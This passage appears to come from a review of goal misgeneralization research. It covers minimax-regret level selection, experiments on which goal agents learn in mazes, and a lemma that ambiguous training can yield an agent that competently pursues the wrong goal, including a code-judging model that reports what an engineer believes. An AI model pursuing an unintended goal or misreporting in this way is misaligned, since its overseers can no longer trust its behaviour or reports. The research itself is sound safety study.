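The control experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Krueger and colleagues have a similar limitation, because they compare agents by reward alone. Zhang and colleagues study block MDPs, decision problems in which each observation can come from only one underlying state, so the agent can in principle recover the state from what it sees. The CoinRun experiments separately count agents that reach the end without the coin. A similar count in the control experiments would have shown whether a low score meant a lack of skill or a different goal.

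### Seeking out the levels that separate the goals

A different approach makes the training process find the revealing levels itself. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the rival goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended one. Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's own:

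$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is a level and $V$ the expected return. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed set of levels. Minimax-regret training instead imagines an adversary that picks the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy has the most regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

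The paper proves one result about each objective, counting a policy as acceptable if it comes within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the objective's best value. If distinguishing levels make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the training set, some policy that is acceptable under ordinary training will pursue the wrong goal after deployment. Under minimax regret, every acceptable policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return after deployment, however the mixture of levels changes.

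If 1% of the coins in CoinRun have moved and each miss lowers the return by 1, the end-seeking policy has an average regret of 0.01, which is within a tolerance of 0.02. An adversary would present only levels with moved coins, where the regret is 1. The guarantee assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a perfect policy has no regret on any level. When the policy can't observe this, the result needs a small correction.

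Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. The table shows roughly how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed to produce the intended behaviour.

| Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish, usually in the same place as the cheese | 1% |
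| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

CoinRun's 2% is therefore not a general threshold, and the amount of evidence needed seems to depend heavily on the rival goal.

The regret-based methods store and train on levels where the current policy seems to have high regret. One of them, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels. With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The most advanced version was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But it used the exact best return for each level, computed with a graph algorithm, and designers would rarely have that value in practice.

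A more realistic version estimated the best return from the highest score achieved so far. In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely scored high there by chance. The estimated best return was therefore too low, and the levels the agent most needed to train on appeared to have little regret.

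The methods also could not amplify distinguishing levels when there were none, unless ACCEL could create one through its edits. When it could, ACCEL prevented the policy from learning the wrong goal, even starting with none. New levels from the simulator supplied the missing evidence, much as the third object did for the robot arm.

Unlike V-REx, regret needs no environment labels and does not count failures that no policy could avoid. In the example with unequal deaths, the intended coin-seeking policy has no regret in either environment, so penalising differences in regret would have favoured it. However, using regret requires someone to be able to generate or revisit levels and reward the agent correctly in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both conditions and warn that real reward functions may be wrong in precisely such rare cases. When a policy is cloned from a fixed set of recordings,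 there is no simulator or reward, but a penalty such as V-REx can still be computed from the available data.

### Which goal does training select?

When the training levels allow several goals, which one an agent learns depends on its network and training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 298 agents trained in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Some agents then had a second training stage with a different object. After training, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, in 100 trials for each of 276 object pairs.

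The agents' preferences between new objects were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young fitted a single score per object for each agent on three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

What an agent would pursue was predicted mainly by how salient the features were and which goals it had learned in the first stage. Shape usually had more influence than colour. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. If the goals of the two stages shared a feature, the shared feature's value grew and the agent learned less about the new feature.

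Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the rewarded object's value to a fixed target $T$. In the simplest version, with equally salient features that do not affect one another, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{T-\varphi\cdot w}{\|\varphi\|^2}\,\varphi$$

where $w$ lists the feature values and $\varphi$ marks the features the object has. With a target of 4, training from zero on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next stage rewards a black cross, that object already has a value of 2 from its shape, so training adds only 1 to each of its features.

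| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After the sequence in the second row, the agent would choose a red ring over a black one, although its latest training rewarded only black objects. An invariance penalty applied during the second stage could not correct this, because that stage contains no red objects, so the agent's preference for red does not affect its behaviour there.

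The full model has 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. They used one network design and one learning algorithm, with a single random seed for each agent.

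The preference for shape may not carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. Both studies used convolutional networks in mazes, so even a similar network and task do not determine which feature an agent will follow. A designer would need to measure salience for the specific objects in the task.

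### Two goals that fit every training level

The case in which no coin ever moves is an instance of a more general problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training condition. They prove a lemma for the case where two such goals diverge substantially under other conditions. If a training method may produce any agent that is fully capable under the training conditions, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal under new conditions.

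Their main interest is training AI systems to report honestly what they have learned. In one example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's opinion work equally well until the model encounters a bug the engineer would miss. Training on more easy code with accurate labels would not distinguish these two strategies, just as training on more levels with the coin at the end would not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end.

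The lemma implies that a penalty that depends only on behaviour in training gives no reason to expect the policy to pursue the intended goal. Such a penalty may prefer one optimal policy to another, for instance one that takes a smoother route through the level, but every policy that is optimal for one goal is also optimal for the other. IRMv1 and V-REx are penalties of this kind when they are computed from a policy's outputs.

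The lemma holds only if the method may return any capable agent, and a designer can try to break that condition. Penalising what a representation contains, changing the network or reordering the training stages can make one goal more likely than the other. The penalty on image features did this for the robots that chose their task by camera angle. The lemma also shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Its likelihood may depend on salience or history.

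Once even a few coins move, the two goals no longer have the same optimal policies and the lemma does not apply. A policy can then learn the wrong goal only because training is imperfect, as in the first result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A penalty could help in this case, provided the moved coins are concentrated in a labelled environment and the levels are otherwise about equally hard.

For situations that training leaves ambiguous, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several policies that all fit the data and asking a person when they disagree. A coin-seeking policy and an end-seeking policy would agree on every training level and disagree as soon as the coin moved. But it is hard to obtain both, because Langosco and colleagues consistently found the same wrong goals when they repeated training from different random starting points. A group of ordinary CoinRun agents would therefore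 probably all run past the coin, with no disagreement to alert a person.
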